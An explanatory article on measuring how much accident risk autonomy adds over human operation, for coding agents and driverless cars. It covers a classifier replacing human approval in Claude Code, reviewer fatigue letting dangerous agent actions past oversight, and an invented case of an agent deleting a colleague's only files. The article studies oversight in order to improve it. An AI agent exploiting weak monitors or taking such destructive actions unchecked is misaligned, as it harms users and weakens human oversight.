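# Measuring how much accident risk autonomy adds compared with human operation

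## What is being measured

The marginal risk of autonomy is the expected harm when an AI system acts without a person deciding each step, minus the expected harm when people operate the same kind of tool for the same work. It can be positive or negative, because autonomy may cause accidents or prevent them. Researchers have estimated all or part of this difference, mostly for driverless cars, and since about 2025 for software agents too.

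For example, when a developer's disk is full, a coding assistant might propose a command that deletes a folder of old files. The developer reads the command, pastes it into a terminal and runs it. With more autonomy, the same model could run the same command itself, check how much space it has freed and move on to the next folder. This removes the developer's chance to notice, before the command runs, if the folder holds the only copy of a colleague's work. It also removes the risk that the developer pastes the command into the wrong window.

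Claude Code, a commercial coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before it ran a command or modified a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users who tired of approving actions could switch off every prompt. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on several plans have started in "auto mode", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, a classifier, a second automated system that sorts actions into acceptable and risky ones, reviews each action in place of the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The default for these sessions has therefore changed from supervised autonomy, in which a person approves each command, to unsupervised autonomy, in which software but no person checks individual actions as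 they happen.

### Autonomy as a design choice

There is no standard definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that even the leading companies differ. OpenAI's definition emphasizes completing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own process and tool use. Tools are functions that the agent can call, for instance to search the web, edit a file or run code. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models, operates in an environment and takes actions in it, which is broad enough for most purposes.

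Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. On this view autonomy is separate from capability, so a weak agent that runs unattended on a narrow job can have more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action. The two also differ in practice. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that models could handle more autonomy than their users gave them, and that new Claude Code users let the agent proceed without any approvals in only about a fifth of sessions.

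Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their running example varies only the role and keeps the same model, tools, computer and request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, splits the work with it and can take over any part at any time. A consultant comments on a plan that the agent carries out and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take direct control. An approver only gives or withholds permission, and an observer mainly watches.

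The other factors need to be held fixed because autonomy is easy to confuse with reach. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day in the background but can only call a calculator, so it has high autonomy and little reach. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three features of a deployment that affect how severe a loss of control over an AI system could be: the importance of the systems it touches, the resources it can reach and the actions it has permission to take. If a company removes approval prompts and grants an agent access to its production servers in the same week, it could not tell from a later rise in incidents which change was responsible.

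Driving has an older scale, set out in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) and explained in plain language in *Levels of Automation* by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. At level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver remains fully responsible. At level 3, the system drives, but the driver must take over on request. At level 4, the system drives within a limited area and needs no human driver. The levels describe the role that the design expects of a person, not what the person actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road is still classified as the driver. The same caution applies where a person must approve a system's actions, because the approver may click "yes" without reading.

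A single product can also operate at different levels of autonomy depending on the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator as asking for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requiring active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declining some high-risk tasks. An incident rate for Operator as a whole would therefore average over quite different levels of autonomy.

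### Marginal risk as a difference in expected harm

Risk here means expected harm: how likely each outcome is, multiplied by how bad it is, added up over all outcomes. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, defines it this way over a stated period of time, and draws the consequence that risk is not a fixed property of a model, since it changes with the conditions of deployment. For accidents the sum breaks down into three factors that people can try to measure:

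Expected harm = exposure × incident rate × average severity

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred, such as miles, tasks or hours. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and severity is the harm that an average incident does. If A stands for the autonomous arrangement and H for the human-operated one, then:

Marginal risk = (exposure × rate × severity) for A − (exposure × rate × severity) for H

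Studies seldom report all of this. More often they compare the two incident rates using a rate ratio or a risk difference. The rate ratio is the autonomous rate divided by the human-operated rate, so a value below 1 means fewer incidents per unit of exposure under autonomous operation. The risk difference is the autonomous rate minus the human-operated rate.

The following numbers are invented. A company's developers complete 10,000 tasks a month with a coding assistant, and an incident is any event that takes at least an hour to repair.

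| Invented example | Developers run the commands | The assistant runs the commands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Incidents per 1,000 tasks | 4 | 2 |
| Expected incidents per month | 40 | 20 |
| Average repair time per incident | 5 hours | 8 hours |
| Expected harm per month | 200 hours | 160 hours |

The rate ratio is 0.5 and the risk difference is minus 2 incidents per 1,000 tasks. The marginal risk is minus 40 hours a month. Autonomy halves the incident rate in this case but reduces harm by only a fifth, because the assistant's incidents take longer to repair. With equal exposure, marginal risk is negative when the rate ratio multiplied by the ratio of severities is below 1. Here that product is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. If the assistant's average incident took 12 hours to repair instead of 8, the rate ratio would still be 0.5, but the marginal risk would be plus 40 hours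 a month.

A ratio and a difference can give opposite impressions of the same data. Suppose autonomy triples the frequency of one rare mistake, from 1 to 3 per million tasks. The rate ratio of 3 sounds alarming, but the risk difference is 2 per million, which at this company amounts to one extra incident in about four years. A rate ratio of 1.1 sounds harmless, but for a mistake that people make in one task out of ten, it means 100 extra incidents a month. Neither the ratio nor the difference includes severity. If the rare mistake destroys a customer database and loses 5,000 hours of work, the expected loss rises by 100 hours a month, which more than cancels the 40 hours saved elsewhere. Because the ratio has no units, researchers can use it to compare a small fleet with a large one. Deciding whether to deploy also requires the difference, the severity and the exposure.

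Autonomy can also change exposure. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that accident risks are likely to grow with the number of users. If the invented company finds unattended work so cheap that it runs 25,000 tasks a month, its monthly repair time doubles from the 200 hours it had with developers to 400. The marginal risk for the same work is still negative, since developers doing 25,000 tasks would have caused 500 hours of repairs. But they might never have done the additional 15,000 tasks, in which case the company is worse off on accidents than before, even though the rate ratio is unchanged.

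### Three comparisons that share a name

In AI policy, "marginal risk" usually refers to a different comparison, in which the baseline is a world without the AI. GovAI gives the example of comparing a model's risks with a situation in which an actor has no access to any AI model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also starts from this baseline. It uses historical frequencies and incident reports to estimate how each step of a harmful scenario would go without language models, and then estimates how much the models add. However, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify whether their baseline excludes modern AI or includes the riskiest models already available, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also describes the term's use as inconsistent.

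To learn whether an agent should ask before it acts, researchers need to compare supervised with unsupervised AI, using the same model, tools and tasks with and without a person who checks. The change to Claude Code offers a comparison of this kind, as do the experiments that compare human approval with automated review. Comparing AI with no AI cannot answer the question, because it only arises once an AI is in use.

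Comparing the AI with a person working alone answers a different question, whether to hand over the work at all. Studies comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers do this. Other comparisons involve an AI and a person working together. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) examines the evaluation of bids for public contracts, and defines marginal risk as the risk of an AI working with a human evaluator minus the risk of two human evaluators.

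One of these comparisons can show that a system adds harm while another shows that the same system reduces it. At another invented company, a month's work leads to 300 hours of repairs when developers work without AI, 150 when an assistant works under supervision, and 200 when it works unsupervised. The unsupervised assistant causes 100 fewer hours of repairs than developers working without AI, but 50 more than the supervised assistant. A vendor who advertised the saving and a safety officer who objected to removing the supervisor would both be right. A report that autonomy "reduces accidents" would be of little use to either of them unless it stated the baseline.

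### Two opposed expectations

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, expect risk to rise with autonomy. Their scale starts with a program in which the model's output has no effect on what happens next. At higher levels the model chooses tools, then decides how long to keep going, and at the top a "fully autonomous" agent writes and executes new code. They collected statements about agents from research, product material, industry surveys and news articles, and sorted the claimed benefits and harms under fourteen values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They then asked how each changes as the system controls more.

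Several mechanisms support the conclusion of Mitchell and colleagues. At a low level of autonomy, an inaccurate model picks the wrong tool, while at a higher level one mistake feeds into the next. Operations that look safe individually can combine into something harmful. People set guardrails for the situations they foresee, so an agent that creates new processes can end up outside those guardrails. An agent that works through the same interface as a human user can delete files or spend money without triggering any warning. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and only human cross-checking revealed the error. They recommend semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise states that the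 risk of losing meaningful oversight "scales with the degree of autonomy granted".

This is a good argument that autonomy creates more ways for things to go wrong, but it does not establish that more things go wrong overall. It lists possible harms but not how often they occur, and it does not subtract the harm people cause when they do the same work. It is also mainly about agents that are "fully autonomous" in a sense that excludes some agents that can run unattended, such as those restricted to a fixed set of tools.

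The opposing expectation is that taking an error-prone or inattentive person out of the process can lower risk. Mitchell and colleagues grant part of the premise themselves when they list among the possible benefits of agents that mood, hunger and lack of sleep do not affect them. A little algebra shows what else the argument needs. Let d be the rate at which the assistant proposes harmful commands, c the person's catch rate (the share of those commands that the person stops), and e the rate of incidents that the person causes independently. Let a be the catch rate of whatever automated check replaces the person. Then:

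Human-operated incident rate = d × (1 − c) + e

Autonomous incident rate = d × (1 − a)

Risk difference = d × (c − a) − e

If nothing replaces the person, a is zero, and autonomy lowers the incident rate only when people cause more incidents than they prevent. An inattentive approver who causes no incidents and stops even a few bad commands is better than nobody. The case for removing that approver therefore depends on how the catch rate of the automated checks that replace them compares with their own. The algebra assumes that the assistant proposes harmful commands equally often in both arrangements. That may be false, since an agent that sees the results of its own commands can correct itself, or can continue with a mistaken approach for longer.

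A reviewer's attention also depends on how much a system asks them to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) gives the example of a safety filter that sends a human reviewer five hundred actions a day. By the three-hundredth routine request, the reviewer may be approving everything, so the filter may not be safer than one that sends five. Turan modelled a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20 percent. The test set was 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. When reliability began to fall after 25 reviews, 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through if the reviewer saw every action, and 42 percent if a filter passed on only 64 percent of actions. Turan assumed this decline in reliability and did not measure it in people. The result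 supports reducing review but not eliminating it, because every dangerous action in the model would get through without review.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails. It recommends that employers and developers keep human reviewers and support them better, with breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors that test whether they are paying attention. If the paper is right about the loss of skill, the human-operated baseline also changes over time. Developers who have spent a year approving an assistant's commands may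 catch fewer bad ones than they did at the start, and autonomy would then compare more favourably with human operation even if the assistant had not improved.

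## Choosing and simulating the human baseline

"Human drivers" can mean several groups, and the choice of group can reverse the result of a comparison. In a hypothetical example, drivers are attentive in 95 percent of the emergencies they meet and crash in 1 percent of those. In the other 5 percent they are drunk, tired or distracted and crash half the time. Overall, they crash in about 3.5 percent of emergencies. An automated car that crashes in 2 percent of the same emergencies has 0.58 times the crash rate of all drivers, but twice the rate of attentive ones. It would prevent crashes if it took over from drivers at random, but add crashes if it took over only from attentive drivers.

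### Which driver to compare with

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same areas. According to Waymo, this shows how its driving changes the status quo, which is usually the first thing researchers ask about a new vehicle technology. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made the same choice for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. The choice is partly practical because public agencies publish estimates of how many miles all vehicles travel in an area. Teoh and colleagues could not split these estimates by time of day or vehicle type, so their baseline includes trucks as well as cars, although passenger vehicles account for over 90 percent of urban miles.

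The all-driver baseline includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones, so it is a low standard for a machine that does neither. Comparing the machine with sober, attentive drivers shows whether it drives as well as a person who is driving properly. Police reports offer some information on how many crashes involved drunk drivers, but calculating a sober baseline also requires the number of miles drunk drivers covered without crashing. Waymo notes that local estimates of both are difficult to produce. Attentive driving is even harder to measure because the same driver loses and regains attention several times in one trip.

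Professional drivers are the natural baseline for a robotaxi, since its passengers might well have taken a taxi instead. These drivers may be better than average because of practice, or worse because of long shifts. Waymo knows of no public data on the crashes and mileage of taxi or ride-hailing drivers that cover the same range of outcomes as the records for drivers in general.

Comparing robotaxis with new cars driven by people separates the effect of the driver from that of the vehicle. Robotaxis are recent models, while many of the cars around them lack automatic emergency braking, so some of the difference in crash rates could come from the age of the cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, has compared Waymo's third-party insurance claims with those of drivers of latest-generation vehicles. Teoh and colleagues point out that insurance data can be hard to obtain or may cover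 only one period and place. Claims also miss some crashes, because not everyone who is hit makes a claim.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A city that wants fewer injuries next year should compare robotaxis with the drivers they would replace, including the bad ones. The average driver is of little use to a regulator deciding whether a particular manoeuvre was acceptable, because the average includes drunk drivers and so doesn't show how people ought to drive.

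### The careful and competent driver in law

British and UN rules use the standard of a "careful and competent" driver. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this as the existing legal benchmark for human driving. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without such vehicles.

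These aims have different baselines. The automated car in the invented example above would make the roads safer if it replaced drivers at random, but it would be less safe than the careful driver. Automated vehicles could also match careful drivers and still add so much traffic that total crashes rise.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft statement, describes three safety standards considered by the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The department now proposes equivalence with careful and competent drivers. It argues that this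 standard is already higher than the average, which includes impaired and distracted drivers, and that nobody has defined a measurable standard above it. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard unambitious, given what the technology can do.

The Act sets the standard, but the principles for applying it are still a draft. The consultation on them ran until September 9, 2026, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) reported that the final statement would go before Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarizing a letter published by a parliamentary committee, reported that the whole framework would be complete in late 2027.

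The draft describes careful and competent driving through behaviours such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, which is close to a professional baseline. The department reasons that if vehicles show these behaviours, they will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. That inference needs separate evidence, because an examiner who watches a car handle a hundred junctions well cannot tell whether it fails at one in a million.

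A UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulation, listed as number 185 in the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle rules, requires automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News expected it to enter into force within about a month, but the Department for Transport, writing a week before the vote, expected early 2027.

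An older rule, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, quantifies the phrase with two mathematical models of a driver, which serve as guidance on whether a human could have prevented a given crash. In the first, once a car cutting in from the next lane has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The driver brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away, and then brakes hard. In the second, the driver predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the threat, gently at first.

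In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 near-crashes that cameras and sensors had recorded in the cars of American volunteers. In each case, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. They removed the volunteer's braking, kept the car at constant speed and let each model decide when to brake. When the car did not react, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

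| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Typical timing against the real driver (median) | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The first model crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly, because its reaction time is the same however urgent the situation. The second sometimes braked when a car in the next lane shifted slightly without leaving that lane, and in five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver. If approval relied on the first model, an automated system could match it and still crash where ordinary people do not. Relying on the second could mean classifying a crash as preventable when no real driver would have prevented it, which would hold the system to a stricter standard than the regulation states.

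Olleja and colleagues used only events that had ended without a crash, which favours the volunteers in the comparison. But only 3 of the 685 events they drew from were crashes, so this probably had little effect on their result. They also excluded distracted drivers, as a test of a careful driver should. Two thirds of the remaining drivers were under 35, and the researchers judged the group to be closer to average or below-average drivers than to careful and competent ones. If that is right, a good model of a careful driver should have braked earlier than the volunteers did, which makes the first model's delay look worse.

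### Rebuilding a crash and replacing a driver

Simulation avoids the shortage of exposure data by holding the situation fixed. Researchers try to estimate the counterfactual directly by asking what an attentive person, or a machine, would have done in a particular crash, rather than how often attentive people crash per mile.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, did this for Chandler, a city near Phoenix, Arizona, where Waymo was already carrying passengers. All of them worked at Waymo. Their procedure had five steps:

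1. They identified all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017 and requested the records. They received usable material for 92 and dropped one more because the road had changed.
2. An outside engineering firm reconstructed how each vehicle had moved, using police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, the vehicles' own data recorders. The firm did not know who wanted the reconstructions or why.
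3. The researchers labelled the people involved. The initiator made the first surprising move, such as running a red light, and the responder had to react to it. The labels do not assign legal fault.
4. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, running in a three-dimensional model of the same street with simulated sensors.
5. They compared the new outcome with the original one and classified the crash as avoided, mitigated, unchanged or worse.

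If a Waymo car that keeps to the speed limit replaces a driver who was speeding, it will reach the junction later and might avoid the crash only because of timing. The researchers therefore shifted the car's starting position so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither took any avoiding action. They also started it far enough away that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle. The software then drove as it normally would.

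The researchers replaced only drivers of passenger vehicles without trailers, on mapped roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour. That left 72 crashes and 91 drivers, of whom 52 were initiators and 39 were responders. The software avoided all 52 crashes when it replaced the initiator. When it replaced the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes, or 82 percent, and reduced the severity of 4 more. In the other 3, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, much as it had hit the original one. The 4 milder crashes all involved someone turning left across the car's path. In one, the speed at impact fell from 51 to 29 miles per hour and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 29 to 12 percent.

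The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the original drivers had run a red light, drifted out of their lane or turned without a safe gap. A system that obeys signals and stays in its lane will not repeat those mistakes. The result confirms that the software avoids some of the common mistakes that lead people to cause fatal crashes.

The responder result is more informative, but it compares the software only with drivers who had been in a fatal crash, so the human success rate was zero by selection. Other drivers may have faced the same sudden left turn and braked in time, leaving no record. The 82 percent success rate therefore does not establish that the software beats a typical driver in these situations, let alone a good one.

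### A model of an attentive driver

Waymo simulated how a better human driver would have handled the same crashes. The model, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), represents a sober person who is looking at the danger when it appears. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) first described the comparison. It calls NIEON a driver "that does not exist in the human population", because no real person is attentive all the time.

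In 2021, Goodall proposed using recordings of everyday driving to estimate the crash rate of people who avoid risky behaviour. Scanlon and colleagues objected that removing one bad habit does not produce an exemplary driver. They cite Flannagan and colleagues (2019), who found that drivers who were not using a phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting. Scanlon's group therefore simulated an exemplary driver instead of calculating its crash rate from records.

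NIEON combines a model of when a person reacts with a model of what the person does. The timing model treats reaction as a change of belief. For example, a driver expects an oncoming car to wait, sees evidence that it is turning, and acts once the evidence is strong enough. The delay therefore depends on how quickly the situation becomes clear, whereas the first model in Regulation 157 has a fixed delay. Waymo estimated these response times from recordings of real driving. Once NIEON reacts, it brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, and the researchers also simulated versions that swerve left or right while braking. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, calls NIEON pioneering because it covers steering as well as braking.

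The test used the Chandler responders, excluding three cases in which the car was struck from behind. In 20 of the remaining 36, Waymo's software had avoided the crash by ordinary careful driving, such as slowing early, without needing an emergency manoeuvre. In the other 16, which did require one, the researchers compared the software with NIEON.

| In the 16 emergencies | Original drivers | NIEON | Waymo's software |
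|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Reduction in estimated serious-injury risk | baseline | 84% | 93% |

The software's crash ratio is 0.25 against the original drivers and 0.67 against NIEON, so most of its apparent advantage disappears when it is compared with a sober, attentive human. Its advantage over NIEON is larger for injury risk than for crashes. The software leaves 7 percent of the original injury risk and NIEON leaves 16 percent, mainly because the software reacted earlier. In three of NIEON's six crashes, it had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

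These numbers are small. The software and NIEON had different crash outcomes in only two cases, both in the software's favour. If they were equally good, both cases would favour the same one half the time. The injury estimates are more consistent, favouring the software in all six of NIEON's crashes, but they come from the same few left-turn collisions.

NIEON also models only the driver's response to an emergency. It starts with Waymo's speed and position when the emergency begins, so its results reflect both Waymo's careful driving and any mistakes up to that point. In one Chandler crash, the original driver was travelling just below the speed limit and the Waymo car was travelling at the limit. NIEON started at Waymo's speed, did not slow down before the impact and ended with a slightly higher injury risk than the original driver. The model therefore leaves out decisive errors that people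 make before an emergency, such as following too closely or approaching a blind corner too fast.

The baseline can change when the software changes. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a software release that slowed down where its predecessor had passed close by. The new release had more simulated collisions than the old one, but its performance relative to the reference driver declined much less, because its new behaviour also changed the point at which that driver began to evade. The release still met Waymo's acceptance criteria. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious, and it may have been, but a baseline that changes with the software can also hide a real decline in performance.

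The engineering society SAE later published the Chandler comparison as *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026). The paper repeats the main figures and adds no new test of the NIEON model. A more demanding test would put NIEON into near-crashes that attentive drivers had survived and compare when the model and the drivers braked, much as Olleja and colleagues did with the UN models.

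### What the simulations assume

NIEON uses a single estimated response time for each situation, but real people's response times vary. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) shows how difficult that variation is to reproduce. Its simulated drivers generally matched the median reaction times of human participants to within 0.2 seconds, but their reaction times varied less. In the more critical of two test scenarios, about a tenth of the human participants crashed without any noticeable reaction, which the model did not reproduce. An attentive baseline leaves out such people deliberately, but omitting them from a baseline of all drivers would be a serious error because they may account for a large share of the crashes.

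The results also depend on how other road users behave. In the Chandler simulations, the other vehicle followed its path without reacting, even when the real driver had braked or swerved. Scanlon and colleagues regard this as conservative, since real drivers often act to prevent a collision. But the simulations also left out most of the surrounding traffic, so a car that swerved into the next lane usually had an empty lane to enter. Engineers face the same difficulty when they simulate what would have happened if a test driver had not taken control. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) gives an example in which a realistic result required a model of the other road users.

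Simulated opponents are becoming more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a system that generates crashes in which simulated people form an intention, notice the risk and respond before the collision. It matches the timing of these stages in real crashes more closely than competing systems do. CrashSim models how people behave in crashes with one another, but it doesn't show whether they would behave the same way towards a car with an empty driver's seat.

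The reconstructions are uncertain because police reports seldom give a vehicle's exact speed or position, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that some crashes in the 2021 study were close to the boundary between a hit and a near miss. They ran every simulation five times and reported the worst result. The outcomes barely changed, but all five runs of a crash started from the same reconstruction, so they tested the software's randomness and not the reconstruction's accuracy.

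The largest gap is in the choice of crashes. Let B be the number of crashes that people have over some amount of driving, and s the share of those that the automated system would avoid in their place. Let n be the number of crashes that the system would have where a person would have had none. Then:

Change in number of crashes = n − s × B

If people have 100 crashes and the system would avoid 90 percent of them, it reduces the total only if it causes fewer than 90 new ones. Researchers can use reconstructed human crashes to estimate the share the system would avoid, but not how many new crashes it would cause.

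Some of the new crashes would happen in situations where people usually avoid a crash, and near-crashes like those studied by Olleja and colleagues can help to find these. Others would happen only because a machine is driving, for example when its sensors fail or when another driver misreads what it is about to do. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* describes a review of 419 simulated collisions from test drives in which a supervisor had taken over and the Waymo car was the responder. Waymo's database of known scenarios had no match for 106 of them, and the company then added new scenarios. The review covered situations that other road users had started, so crashes that the machine starts need separate tests.

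The Chandler studies estimated severity from the first impact alone, but harm can also come later. Teoh and colleagues recall the crash in which a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A simulation that ended at first contact would have missed the dragging.

### Human baselines for software agents

A software agent can likewise be compared with different people. If the baseline is an expert working without AI, as when a company decides whether to hand the work to an agent, the data will lack mistakes the expert didn't report. An engineer who deletes the wrong folder and restores it from a backup may never mention it, whereas an agent's commands usually leave a log. This underreporting makes people look safer than they are. The choice of expert also matters, since a company's best engineer may not be the person who would otherwise have done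 the job.

A user who reads every prompt is the software counterpart of NIEON. This baseline is used to estimate how much safety human approval could provide at its best. Researchers can pay people to read carefully for an hour, but that does not show how many would still do so after a month. A user can also read a whole command without understanding what it will delete.

For a company considering removing its approval prompts, the baseline is how users actually behave. That behavior is hard to measure because a log records the click but not whether the user read anything first. Some people already let the agent run without any approvals, as The Decoder's figure for new Claude Code users indicates, so a realistic baseline includes some unsupervised work.

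The choice of human baseline can also determine whether autonomy appears to add or reduce risk. Suppose an agent proposes 10 harmful commands per 1,000 tasks. A careful user catches 90 percent of them, an ordinary user 40 percent and an automated check 70 percent. If the users cause no incidents of their own, there is 1 incident with the careful user, 6 with the ordinary user and 3 with the automated check. Replacing a company's user with the check therefore adds 2 incidents per 1,000 tasks if that user is careful, and prevents 3 if the user is ordinary.

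Simulated people can stand in for real ones in this field too. Turan's model of a reviewer who gets tired is one example, but it still needs to be tested against real people, as Olleja and colleagues tested the UN models. A study that uses real people for comparison needs to report who they were, what tools and how much time they had, and whether they knew that some of the commands were dangerous. That knowledge matters because people who expect dangerous commands read more carefully than people who are trying to finish their work.

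In software, unlike in driving, researchers can copy the starting conditions exactly instead of reconstructing them from police reports. They can give an expert, a supervised agent and an unsupervised agent the same files and settings. They still have to choose the tasks carefully, because a test built from past human mistakes would have the same gap as the Chandler sample and leave out tasks that people complete without trouble but an agent struggles with.

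## Comparing driverless-car crash rates with human drivers

Crash records from real traffic include the new crashes that the Chandler simulations could not count. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that they were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used another method on earlier data and found 81 percent fewer. The two results are close even though the groups counted crashes differently and their injury rates for human drivers in San Francisco differ by a factor of five.

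### Counting the same kind of crash

The driverless crash counts come from reports required by the Standing General Order, a federal rule NHTSA issued in 2021. Companies must report a crash if automated driving was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Until June 2025, this covered any contact that caused, or allegedly caused, an injury or any property damage, however minor. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

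Human crash counts usually come from police reports, which leave out most minor crashes. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) gives the reporting threshold as $1,000 of damage in California and $300 in Arizona. Drivers also fail to report many crashes above the threshold. A study for NHTSA estimated that the police never hear about 60 percent of crashes that only damage property and 32 percent of crashes that injure someone.

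Comparing all Waymo crashes with police-reported human crashes is misleading, because most of the Waymo crashes were too minor for an ordinary driver to have called the police. Teoh and colleagues found 372 driverless Waymo crashes on public roads between July 2021 and December 2024, or about 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The ratio of these rates is 1.8, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars crash almost twice as often as people.

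Nobody knows how many minor crashes are missing from the human data, so any attempt to add them to the human crash rate depends on which estimate is used. Scanlon and colleagues applied two published estimates of underreporting to national data for 2022. One gave 8.9 crashed vehicles per million miles and the other 19.8. They also cite a study that used recordings from cars in San Francisco, mostly driven for ride-hailing services, and estimated 64.9 crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet with 15 minor crashes per million miles could look much better or much worse than human drivers, depending on which figure it was compared with.

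For this reason, the main comparisons use more serious outcomes that both kinds of record capture fairly well, such as a reported injury, an inflated airbag, or a serious injury or death. Scanlon and colleagues advise against using towing as a measure of severity, because a company may tow a driverless car when only a sensor is damaged.

The federal order changed on June 16, 2025. Companies must now report a crash without injuries only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage, involved a single vehicle, or involved the automated car striking another vehicle or an object (Waymo, 2025). A company must therefore report a light bump if its robotaxi hit the other car, but may not have to if the other car hit the robotaxi. No human crash record has this asymmetry, so Waymo stopped publishing a comparison for crashes with any property damage. The change should not affect the comparisons for injuries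 and airbags, since companies must still report all of those crashes.

### Why vehicles are the right unit

A driverless fleet's crash rate is the number of times its cars crashed divided by the miles they drove. The human rate must therefore also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts as two.

Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. Their rate is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles. A robotaxi also drives 100 miles and then collides with someone outside its fleet, so its rate is 1 per 100 miles. The robotaxi appears to crash twice as often as people, although each of the three vehicles crashed once in 100 miles. Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes gives the human drivers a rate of 2 per 200 miles, or 1 per 100 miles, the same as the robotaxi's.

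American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Scanlon and colleagues identified five earlier publications that had compared crashes per mile for human drivers with crashed vehicles per mile for driverless cars. This mistake would make a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver appear to crash 78 percent more often.

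Counting vehicles does not measure total harm. A crash that injures four people counts the same as one that injures a single person, because the federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash.

### Matching the roads and correcting the human count

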